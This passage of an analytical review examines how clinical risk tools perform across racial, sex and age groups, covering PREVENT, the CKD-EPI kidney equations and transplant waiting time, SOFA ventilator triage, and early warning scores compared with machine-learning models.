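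Yan and colleagues reached their favourable conclusion partly because they relied on a calibration slope. Their slope is 1 when observed risk rises by one percentage point for every point of predicted risk, even if all the predictions are too high by the same amount. For example, if patients with predictions of 4% and 8% have observed risks of 3% and 7%, the slope is 1 but the average prediction is 20% too high. Asian Indian patients had a slope of 0.99, but their ratio of predicted to observed risk was at least 1.23. Yan and colleagues also compared PREVENT with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which substantially overestimated risk in every group.

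The Sutter ratios are probably too high, though, because they seem to compare ten-year predictions with events recorded over an average of about eight years, with no correction for patients who left early. Au and colleagues did make that correction. A rough adjustment for follow-up length lowers the Chinese ratio from 1.54 to about 1.3, almost the same as at Kaiser, and the Hispanic ratio from 1.06, which looks excellent, to about 0.8. The two studies therefore have similar results for Chinese adults, and PREVENT may underestimate risk in Hispanic adults.

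### Ranking patients from different groups

The usual C statistic for a subgroup compares patients only with others in the same subgroup. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (August 2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed a group-level statistic that uses every pair in which at least one patient belongs to the subgroup. One version uses the time until an event, and the other uses only whether an event occurred. They applied the statistic to PREVENT's estimates for heart attack and stroke in 166,088 patients from Truveta, a US health-records platform.

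| Group | Within group, by time | Group-level, by time | Within group, yes or no | Group-level, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

The within-group figures for Asian, Black and white patients are almost identical, but their group-level figures differ, so the new statistics do detect differences in how PREVENT ranks members of one group against everyone else. However, the two versions of the group-level statistic give conflicting results about which groups are worse off. Asian and Hispanic patients have the best results on the version that uses time to an event and the worst on the version that uses only whether an event occurred, while publicly insured patients have the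 opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues call the patterns "related but not identical", which understates the problem for anyone who wants to know which group PREVENT serves badly.

A difference in ranking across groups can arise even when every risk estimate is correct. Suppose everyone in one group has a true risk of 10%, everyone in another has a true risk of 5%, and a score reports both correctly. Every patient in the first group then ranks above every patient in the second, whether or not they have a heart attack. The cross-group statistic, which compares patients who have a heart attack in one group with healthy patients in the other, is therefore 1 when the heart attack patients are from the first group and 0 when they are from the second.

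In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in Truveta records for 554,675 adults. The cross-group C statistic for white and Asian patients was 0.849 in one direction and 0.679 in the other. They still describe PREVENT as fair. Calibration within each group is more informative than either figure for decisions about statins, because the guideline threshold is based on a patient's own risk, not their rank among patients.

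### Local models and longer lists of inputs

If the form of PREVENT's equations limited their accuracy, a more flexible model fitted to local patients should do much better. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, using Duke University's health system in North Carolina, where about a quarter of the patients were Black. They compared the published equations with a Cox model (a standard regression for the time until an event) fitted to Duke's records, a neural network, and PREVENT with recalibrated output. They assessed five-year predictions by race, sex and socioeconomic group.

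PREVENT's C statistic was 0.77 for both sexes among the 127,151 patients with complete records. Local adaptation hardly changed discrimination and improved calibration only modestly. A particular group could still have gained more than the average, but the results give little reason to think that a neural network would rank patients much better with the same information.

Hong and colleagues also ran PREVENT on 406,230 patients, replacing any missing measurements with the median for patients of the same race and sex. A hospital that did this would bring race back into the calculation, even though the equation omits it.

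Adding inputs also makes a model less simple. QRISK3, a British cardiovascular risk score, uses more inputs than PREVENT. They include ethnicity, deprivation and other illnesses, according to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*. The calibration of earlier British tools varied between white, South Asian and Black patients.

Allery, Pineda Moncusi and colleagues, in *Mitigating health inequities with machine learning* (August 2026), used the records of 2.4 million people in England to test whether ethnic groups need separate models. They fitted 104 models for particular ethnic groups and compared them with models for the whole population. Some models used inputs from existing tools such as QRISK3, while others used inputs selected algorithmically from 51 candidates by LASSO (a regression that drops weak predictors), random forests or boosted trees.

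The ethnicity-specific models generally performed about as well as the all-ethnicity model in discrimination and net benefit, and were somewhat better calibrated. The AUC improved by 2% for African people and by 6% for Arab people, though the gain for Arab people varied widely between models. Choosing the inputs by algorithm made more difference on average than fitting a separate model for each group, raising the AUC by 3% over models that used QRISK3's inputs.

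That comparison is not a direct test of QRISK3. Everyone in the study had caught COVID-19, and the models predicted cardiovascular events within a year of infection, while QRISK3 estimates ten-year risk in ordinary prevention. Its inputs could be well suited to estimating ten-year risk and still omit factors that matter after an infection.

### Simplicity, old data and missing checks

Old data probably explain much of the general overestimation by the Pooled Cohort Equations, since most of the studies behind them began in the 1970s and 1980s. PREVENT is also a regression with few inputs, but its developers used newer data, and Yan and colleagues found it better calibrated in every racial and ethnic group they examined. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, PREVENT also predicted cardiovascular death more accurately, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.71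 for the Pooled Cohort Equations. The advantage was similar across racial groups, though the cohort had only 55 such deaths. PREVENT also added kidney function and statin use, so newer data may not explain all of the improvement.

There is less evidence that the fixed form of these equations causes the problem. *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Neural Network Survival Models with the Pooled Cohort Equations* found that neural networks ranked patients by risk about as well as the older equations, or somewhat better, in each of the four race and sex groups. The data came from the same cohorts used to develop the equations, which may have made the equations look better than they are. Still, together with the Duke results, this suggests that flexibility alone adds little when the inputs stay the same.

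A short list of inputs is a more plausible cause of the differences between groups. In the Sutter data, Filipino and Mexican patients were similar in age, weight, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. PREVENT overestimated risk for the Filipino patients but not for the Mexican patients, so something outside its inputs must differ between them. It isn't clear which inputs developers should add. The full version of PREVENT did not close the gaps at Kaiser, and Wang, Tian and colleagues found that social factors such as education and insurance barely improved predictions.

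Missing checks allow errors to persist but do not explain their origin. In *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, assessors examining the Pooled Cohort Equations for racial bias could not judge whether missing data or loss of patients during follow-up differed by race, because the developers had not reported either. Subgroup calibration would have been easier to check, and Barda and colleagues found large errors when they checked it.

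Finding an error doesn't reveal its cause, and the right fix may depend on the cause. *Against reflexive recalibration* gives the example of the Framingham model for heart disease, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers recalibrated it by substituting each population's average risk factors and disease rate, but did not discuss why the estimates were wrong.

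Suppose a group has fewer heart attacks than predicted because many of its high-risk members already take statins. Recalibrating the score to the lower rate would make it match the records, but it would also lower the risk estimates for members who are not taking statins, and some of them would fall below the threshold for being prescribed one.

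## Kidney function and organ failure scores, with and without race as an input

For about two decades, US laboratories estimated kidney function with standard equations that multiplied the result for Black patients by a fixed factor, because the developers had found that the estimate was otherwise too low for them on average. SOFA, a score for organ failure in intensive care, relies partly on the same blood test as those equations but doesn't adjust for race. Either tool could give Black patients lower priority for care. Critics could find the problem with the kidney equations by reading them, but researchers found the problem with SOFA only when they compared deaths between racial groups.

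### Two men with the same blood test

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To measure it directly, a clinic has to inject a marker such as iothalamate and track how fast the body clears it. Doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a muscle waste product that is also an input to MELD. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a higher level means a lower estimated rate, or eGFR.

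A research group called CKD-EPI published a widely used equation in 2009. *Determination of the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate* gives it as

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. The reference level κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. When creatinine is above the reference level, the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect.

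For a white man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6, four times the reference level, the creatinine term is 4^−1.209, or 0.187, and the age term is 0.704. His eGFR is therefore 141 × 0.187 × 0.704, or 18.6. For a Black man of the same age and creatinine, it is 18.6 × 1.159, or 21.5.

In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, and waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney. That threshold lies between these results, so the white man could start waiting but the Black man could not. At age 50, a Black man needed a creatinine of about 3.83 to qualify, compared with 3.39 for a white man. If the Black man's eGFR was falling by two points a year, he lost about a year and a half of waiting time because of the factor, unless he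 started dialysis first.

### Why the equation included race

According to *Kidney function estimation equations*, the developers fitted the equation to data from 8,254 people with directly measured GFR and tested it on 3,896 others. They tried several inputs in a stepwise regression and kept creatinine, age, sex and race. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* attributes the race factor of 1.159 to Black participants having higher measured GFR, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level. Another equation made a larger adjustment, and *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) gives the range as 16% to 21%.

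Doctors often attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, but *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* describes the difference as more cultural than biological. The regression could not identify the cause, because it estimated only the average difference in those studies.

Critics could easily find the race factor because it was in the published equation, and laboratories often printed two results on the same report, one of them for Black patients. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a critique of race adjustments across medicine, Vyas and colleagues (2020) objected that the factor made Black patients look healthier and could delay specialist care and transplants. Determining which of the two results was more accurate required measuring GFR.

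Many hospitals responded by reporting the non-Black result for everyone. According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, doing this nationwide would raise the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people. Some of them would benefit from earlier care, but others would be diagnosed only because their kidney function was underestimated.

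In July 2020 two US kidney organisations set up a task force, whose work *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes. After ten months it recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation. The developers had refitted all the weights without race, so the new equation was not just the old one minus its last term:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

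Here α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The results for the two men change as follows:

| Equation | White man, creatinine 3.6 | Black man, creatinine 3.6 | Creatinine at which a man of 50 reaches an eGFR of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 3.39 if white, 3.83 if Black |
| 2021 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 3.56 |

The Black man now qualifies, but a white man has to be slightly sicker than before to qualify. The new equation fits one curve to two groups that differed in the data, so the curve falls between them. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the equation underestimates GFR in Black people and slightly overestimates it in others. The overestimate affects more people. According to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, the new equation lowers the estimated number of people in the US with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million.

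### Accuracy against the use of race

In their review *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues defend the accuracy of the old race factor. They argue that it was meant to keep the estimates calibrated in both groups, and that without it Black patients look less healthy than they probably are, which can lead to wrong diagnoses and needless treatment. If policymakers want Black patients to receive more kidneys, even at the expense of sicker white patients, Coots and colleagues think they should confront that trade-off directly instead of using an estimate they know to be too low.

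The argument is strongest for drug doses, where nobody gains from an inaccurate estimate. A doctor who thinks a patient's kidneys are weaker than they are may prescribe too little of a drug or avoid it. Even so, US practice is moving away from using race in dosing. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for race-free eGFR in decisions about medication. But the formula they want to replace, Cockcroft-Gault, uses age, weight, sex and creatinine and never included race, so the change is also about accuracy.

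One objection to the factor is that it applies equally to everyone recorded as "Black", although people in that category differ greatly in ancestry, diet and build. A factor fitted to American studies may also be wrong elsewhere. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared ethnic groups in the Netherlands. With the 2009 equation, people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had an eGFR 3 to 5 points higher than people of non-African descent. Without the factor, or with the 2021 equation, theirs was about 9 to 10 points lower. The choice of equation determined which group seemed to have healthier kidneys, and comparing the estimates cannot show which equation was right.

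A race term can also improve a score's calibration in the data used to develop it but worsen it in other hospitals. Coots and colleagues discuss an American Heart Association score that predicts death among people hospitalized with heart failure. The score gives Black patients a lower risk because fewer of them died in the development data. One possible explanation is that the Black patients who reached those hospitals had unusually good access to care. Coots and colleagues warn that the score might underestimate Black patients' risk in hospitals that mainly serve the poor.

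Removing race may also do less harm than the loss of calibration suggests. Coots and colleagues fitted two simple models of diabetes risk to about 18,000 Americans, one with race and one without. The model without race was badly miscalibrated, but 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from both. Most of the other 6% were close to the screening threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening roughly balance. Including race raised the estimated total benefit by only 0.2%.

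That reassurance does not extend to the transplant list. A person just below a well-chosen screening threshold loses little by going unscreened, but transplant candidates start to accrue waiting time only when their eGFR falls to 20. An error that puts a patient at 21 instead of 20 can therefore delay that start while other patients move ahead.

Another solution is to replace race with cystatin C, a blood protein that also indicates how well the kidneys filter and does not show the racial difference seen in creatinine. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled tests of equations that use both substances and found the same average error, 1.8 points, in Black and non-Black people, though the interval for Black people was wide, from 6.1 points in one direction to 2.6 in the other. Coots and colleagues also consider the version with cystatin C approximately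 calibrated. But the test is relatively expensive and many places do not offer it, so the task force recommended the creatinine-only equation, which still has unequal errors.

### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US waiting lists, prohibited race-based eGFR in July 2022. At first the change did not help people already on the list. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* announced a second rule, effective January 5, 2023, that required hospitals to find Black candidates whose eligibility the old equations had delayed and to backdate their waiting time to when they would have qualified without the race factor.

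HealthDay (2026) reports the main evaluation, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, of 181,314 kidney candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025 hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 people, who gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a policy and measures how far the rate jumps when the policy begins. Transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, while the change among everyone else was 0.6, too small to distinguish from zero. Rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month in both groups, so the decline does not suggest that the policy's effect was wearing off for Black candidates in particular.

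The results by donor type make it more likely that the policy caused the increase. ConsultantLive reports that Black candidates received more kidneys from deceased donors, which hospitals allocate partly by waiting time, but no more from living donors, who usually choose the recipient.

The correction depended on old laboratory records, which many patients did not have. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 regained waiting time, ranging from one month to 21 years, while 104 lacked the necessary records. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Patients who had seen a kidney specialist early and had regular blood tests could prove that the equation had delayed them. Patients who first saw a specialist when they needed dialysis often could not prove this,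 although the equation may not have been what delayed them.

More specialties have since moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). SOFA never included race, so there was no race input to remove.

### How SOFA ranked patients for ventilators

SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function, for a total of 0 to 24. It scores the lungs by oxygen levels, the heart and circulation by blood pressure and the drugs needed to support it, the liver by bilirubin, clotting by platelets, the brain by a coma scale, and the kidneys by creatinine. The man with a creatinine of 3.6 gets three of the four kidney points, whatever his race.

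Experts designed SOFA to describe how ill patients with sepsis were. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and hospitals wrote it into their crisis standards of care, which are plans for rationing ventilators and intensive care beds during shortages. Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) explain in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* that planners wanted a consistent way to save as many lives as possible, and therefore favoured patients with low scores. Few hospitals put the plans into effect, so studies of them mostly estimate what would have happened.

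The plans divided the scale into priority tiers at different points. A system from Pennsylvania gave top priority to patients with scores below 6, one from New York to those below 8, and one from Maryland to those below 9. A patient with a score of 7 would be in the second tier in Pennsylvania and the first in the other two. In a severe shortage, only patients in the first tier would get beds. The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lowered the priority of some patients with serious chronic illnesses.

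### Equal scores, unequal deaths

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested these tiers on 95,549 Black and White patients admitted to intensive care at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The researchers calculated each score from the worst values recorded within 24 hours before or after admission, counted missing values as normal, and compared deaths among patients in the same hospital. Some patients had more than one hospital stay, so the results cover 111,885 stays, 16,688 of them by Black patients.

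The median score was 4 in both groups, so a comparison of scores alone would have shown almost nothing. Subtracting the published counts for one tier system from those for another gives the death rates for narrower bands of scores:

| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died | Tier in Pennsylvania | Tier in New York | Tier in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
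| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 12–14 | 43.8% | 43.3% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 or more | 68.6% | 60.6% | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Black patients died less often than White patients in most score bands, though not at 9 to 11. After Miller and colleagues accounted for differences between hospitals, Black patients in the top Pennsylvania tier had 35% lower odds of death than White patients in that tier. They also report 2% lower odds at equal scores, but that figure comes from an interaction term, which usually describes a difference per point of the score.

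The kidney points account for part of the gap. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney score, as expected if creatinine overstates how badly their kidneys are working. But Black patients had 9% higher odds of death than White patients with the same platelet score. The odds did not differ significantly for the other four organ scores.

Treatment decisions could also explain some of the gap, because 10% of White patients had limits on their care, such as a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 6% of Black patients. But the association between race, score and death persisted among patients receiving full treatment.

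Miller and colleagues estimated how many Black patients SOFA would rank too low. They raised the cutoffs for Black patients by about two points, so that those eligible for a bed had the same adjusted odds of death as eligible White patients. In a severe shortage under the Pennsylvania system, this change would have moved 2,601 stays by Black patients (15.6%) into the top tier. The corresponding figures were 1,501 for New York and 1,086 for Maryland. In a mild shortage under the Pennsylvania system, 379 of the 669 stays in the bottom tier would have moved up.

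These counts probably overstate the number ranked too low. Of the Black patients in the 2,601 stays with scores of 6 or 7, 9.4% died, compared with 3.8% of the White patients already in the top tier. Black patients in the study were almost eight years younger on average than White patients, and those with low scores died at a lower rate. This lowers the average mortality of Black patients in the top tier, so many sicker Black patients can be added before it matches the average for White patients. But a doctor with one bed left needs to know the risk of the particular patients competing for it. If survival was the only criterion, Black patients with scores of 6 or 7 did deserve priority over White patients with the same scores, 11.1% of whom died, but the figures do not show that all 2,601 stays belonged in the top tier.

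Two studies from Yale's hospitals, which drew on many of the same COVID-19 patients, found higher SOFA scores among Black patients. Tolchin and colleagues found that Black patients had 49% higher odds than White patients of scoring 6 or more. This alone doesn't prove the score wrong, because the Black patients could have been sicker. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) also compared deaths. Black patients had higher scores on average, but 11% of them died, compared with 15% of White patients. However, the White patients were much older, with a median age of 75 compared with 62. After adjustment for age, SOFA score, other illnesses and insurance, the odds of death were about the same (odds ratio 1.09 for Black patients relative to White patients, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.54). SOFA doesn't account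 for age, which could explain most of the apparent racial bias in these hospitals.

### Same blood test, opposite errors

At the same level of kidney function, Black patients in these US studies had higher creatinine on average, so an uncorrected score makes their kidneys look worse. Worse kidney function brings higher priority on the transplant list, so correcting for race delayed Black patients there. But in a crisis plan, patients with worse organ function get lower priority, and leaving out a correction could deny Black patients a ventilator. A general ban on race as an input would solve the transplant problem but not the ventilator problem, and it would rule out the adjustment that Miller and colleagues tested, which used higher cutoffs for Black patients.

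Public scrutiny focused on the kidney equation, whose error was visible in the formula. The equation became a national controversy, and within about two years of Vyas and colleagues' article the transplant network had prohibited race-based versions. SOFA dates from the 1990s, but planners wrote it into their protocols before anyone had established whether Black and White patients with equal scores were equally likely to survive. A reader who knew about creatinine could have suspected an error in SOFA's kidney points, as Miller and colleagues did. But nobody could have worked out from the formula that the platelet points would err in the opposite direction, or what the total effect would be. Like SOFA, most of the instruments that Obra and colleagues examined have no race term.

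### A longer list of inputs, and one extra number

If SOFA errs because it is crude, a more detailed score should do better. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested this on 166,751 patients. They examined SOFA, a ten-input score called OASIS and the much longer APACHE IVa, whose developers used 142 variables, including age, diagnosis and chronic illness. APACHE IVa is a regression, so the study compares short and long formulas, not formulas and machine learning. The calibration ratios for deaths in hospital were:

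| Score | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| OASIS | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.05 |

APACHE IVa and OASIS both predicted too many deaths in every group, probably in part because intensive care had improved since they were developed. Even after a single recalibration, the ratio for Black patients would be 13% higher than for White patients with APACHE IVa and 21% higher with OASIS. Sarkar and colleagues could not calculate these ratios for SOFA because it gives points rather than probabilities. They found that Black patients, and to a lesser extent Hispanic patients, died less often than White and Asian patients in several SOFA score bands.

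APACHE IVa, the longer score, ranked patients better than OASIS, with C statistics of 0.86 to 0.89 across the groups, compared with 0.75 to 0.77. But it still overestimated risk the most for Black patients. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested APACHE IVa in a national database and OASIS at one Boston hospital. Miller and colleagues used the same national database, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

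Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the scores treat long-standing abnormalities as new. A patient whose creatinine has been high for years may have deteriorated less than the points imply. A record of the patient's usual creatinine might fix this, but more measurements from the first day in intensive care would not.

Age is a simpler addition. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals during the pandemic. They selected the sample so that 90% had COVID-19, as might happen in a severe surge. Using the Chicago-area hospitals, they fitted a new score:

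SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Each decade of age adds as much to the score as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 9 has a combined score of 12.1, while a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 has 17.5, so the younger patient now comes first despite having more organ failure.

Adding age to SOFA raised the C statistic from 0.54 to 0.62 in St. Louis-area hospitals whose data were not used to fit the score, though both values are poor. New York's three tiers scored 0.51, barely better than chance. SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 and 14% of patients over 80 would die, but the actual death rates were 5% and 31%.

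Including age also narrowed the racial gap, though the formula still ignored race. In the Chicago-area hospitals, the calibration ratio for Black patients was 30% higher than for White patients with SOFA alone and 17% higher with age included. In St. Louis, the difference fell from 20% to 14%. Black patients tend to become critically ill at a younger age, so a score that ignores age overestimates risk for many of them. Many states had removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, so a measure against age discrimination may have made the plans less accurate for Black patients. Tests of SOFA-2, a revision of the score published in 2025, should likewise compare deaths by race among patients with equal scores, not only C statistics.

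The pneumonia scores, several of which already include age, show less sign of racial bias. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (Bradley, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) evaluates seven of them, including CURB-65, in 6,479 White and 1,780 Black patients in Louisville, Kentucky. Six ranked patients by risk of death about equally well in both groups; CURB-65, for example, had a C statistic of 0.73 in White patients and 0.74 in Black patients. The seventh, a set of criteria from two US medical societies, did better in Black patients (0.87, against 0.81 in White patients).

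Bradley and colleagues conclude that most of the scores perform equally well, but their main evidence is about how well the scores rank patients by risk. SOFA and APACHE IVa also ranked Black and White patients about equally well, yet overestimated Black patients' risk. A rough check on calibration is to compare the share of patients a score labels severe with the share who died. CURB-65 labelled 37.5% of White patients severe and 7.5% died, which is 5.0 severe labels per death. It labelled 25.1% of Black patients severe and 5.6% died, which is 4.5 per death. The Pneumonia Severity Index differed in the opposite direction, with 8.1 severe labels per death for White patients and 9.1 for Black patients. Neither difference is large.

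## Hospital warning scores compared directly with machine learning

Hospitals use early warning scores to find patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse. Nurses record vital signs every few hours, and the score combines them into a single number. When the number is high, a doctor or a rapid response team comes to the patient. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate and that delays in stepping up their care are associated with more deaths. Machine-learning models can do the same job, so researchers can run both on the same patients.

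### One patient, two tools

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for seven observations. An invented patient might score as follows:

| Observation | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 95 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
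| Total | | 6 |

Hospitals commonly treat a score of 5 as moderate risk and 7 as high risk. England requires its acute hospitals to use a revised version, NEWS2, and recommends an urgent review at 5 or more, as Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients with a form of respiratory failure that keeps their oxygen saturation low, but this attempt to make a simple score fit one subgroup better seems to have failed. Among 48,898 admissions at risk of that condition, *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* reports a C statistic of 0.860 for NEWS2 and 0.881 for the original.

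eCARTv5 is a boosted-tree model with 97 inputs, which Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. It uses vital signs too, but adds age, blood tests, nurses' assessments, the time of day and recent trends. Its most important input is the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours. Suppose a second patient has the same readings as the one in the table, but was breathing 34 times a minute overnight. Both score 6 on NEWS, while eCARTv5 can give them different risks.

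The developers trained eCARTv5 on 901,491 admissions. They divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and fitted the trees to predict whether the patient would die or move to intensive care during a block, using the data at its start. Its scores run from 0 to 100, with alerts at 93 (moderate risk) and 97 (high risk).

### Comparisons of overall accuracy

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died on the ward or moved from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and both versions of NEWS are simple point scores. Edelson and colleagues class the commercial Rothman Index and Epic Deterioration Index as AI, a category in which they include logistic regression.

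| Score | C statistic | Stays with a moderate-risk alert | Deteriorating patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% |

A hospital that replaced NEWS with eCARTv5 would have had 41,540 fewer patients with alerts at this threshold but missed 66 more who deteriorated. Switching to the Epic index, the most widely available of the commercial scores, would have led to both more alerts and more missed patients.

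Edelson and colleagues report accuracy by hospital but not by race, sex or age, so their results don't show whether the extra missed patients came mainly from one group. Accuracy varied less between hospitals with eCARTv5 than with NEWS. Across the seven hospitals, the C statistic ranged from 0.784 to 0.870 for NEWS and from 0.866 to 0.931 for eCARTv5. Both were least accurate at the hospital with the oldest patients, 95% of whom were White.

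This paper and the validation study by Churpek and colleagues both list AgileMD, the company that obtained US clearance for eCARTv5, among their authors' affiliations. The comparison also slightly favoured eCARTv5, because the researchers calculated it afterwards from stored records, while the two commercial rivals had run live. When Churpek and colleagues calculated eCARTv5 both ways for the same stays, the C statistic was 0.825 from stored records and 0.817 live, so this advantage explains little of its lead.

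Newer comparisons also often report only overall accuracy. In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission* (2026), boosted trees had a C statistic of 0.82 on patients outside the development data, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.67 for NEWS. Logistic regression therefore achieved most of the boosted trees' improvement over NEWS.

In *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (2024), Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues did try to measure bias. They trained several models, including language models that used the triage nurse's notes, on 174,393 emergency admissions in Salford, England. All the models they assessed for bias scored better than NEWS on the generalised entropy index, and the researchers concluded that the models' decisions were less biased. But the index combines inequality between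 groups with inequality between individuals, and a model that makes no mistakes gets the best score, 0, so a more accurate model will tend to score better even if its mistakes fall mostly on one group. About 90% of the records were for White British patients, so errors in any other group would have had little effect on the index.

### Better for every group, with some wider gaps

Churpek and colleagues give the most detailed subgroup results. They tested eCARTv5, NEWS and MEWS on 1,769,461 admissions to 21 hospitals that had not supplied the training data. These are the C statistics for some of the groups:

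| Group | NEWS | eCARTv5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.775 | 0.844 | 0.069 |
| Men | 0.761 | 0.824 | 0.063 |
| Aged 18–33 | 0.770 | 0.861 | 0.091 |
| Aged 49–64 | 0.755 | 0.827 | 0.072 |
| Aged 65–78 | 0.758 | 0.822 | 0.064 |
| Aged 79 or over | 0.776 | 0.832 | 0.056 |
| Asian | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.068 |
| Black | 0.769 | 0.831 | 0.062 |
| White | 0.764 | 0.833 | 0.069 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.746 | 0.814 | 0.068 |
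| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.772 | 0.862 | 0.090 |

eCARTv5 ranked patients better than NEWS in every group, and NEWS ranked them better than MEWS. Yet the gap between women and men grew from 0.011 under MEWS to 0.014 under NEWS and 0.020 under eCARTv5. From NEWS to eCARTv5, the range across age groups almost doubled, from 0.021 to 0.039, because ranking improved most for the youngest patients and least for the oldest. The gap between Black and White patients shrank and reversed, from 0.005 in favour of Black patients to 0.002 in favour of White patients.

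So a hospital should choose eCARTv5 if it wants the best ranking for each group, or MEWS, the least accurate of the three, if it wants men and women ranked equally well. Choosing MEWS would be hard to defend, at least on a ward with enough nurses to answer every alert.

The model's flexible form probably did not cause the wider gap between the sexes. An earlier version, eCARTv2, is a logistic regression, and its gap was 0.022. In the largest of the three health systems, the regression had a higher C statistic than eCARTv5 (0.812 against 0.807), which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that eCARTv5 did best in every hospital. That system had more missing nursing assessments and breathing trends, and a model can benefit from those extra inputs only if staff record them.

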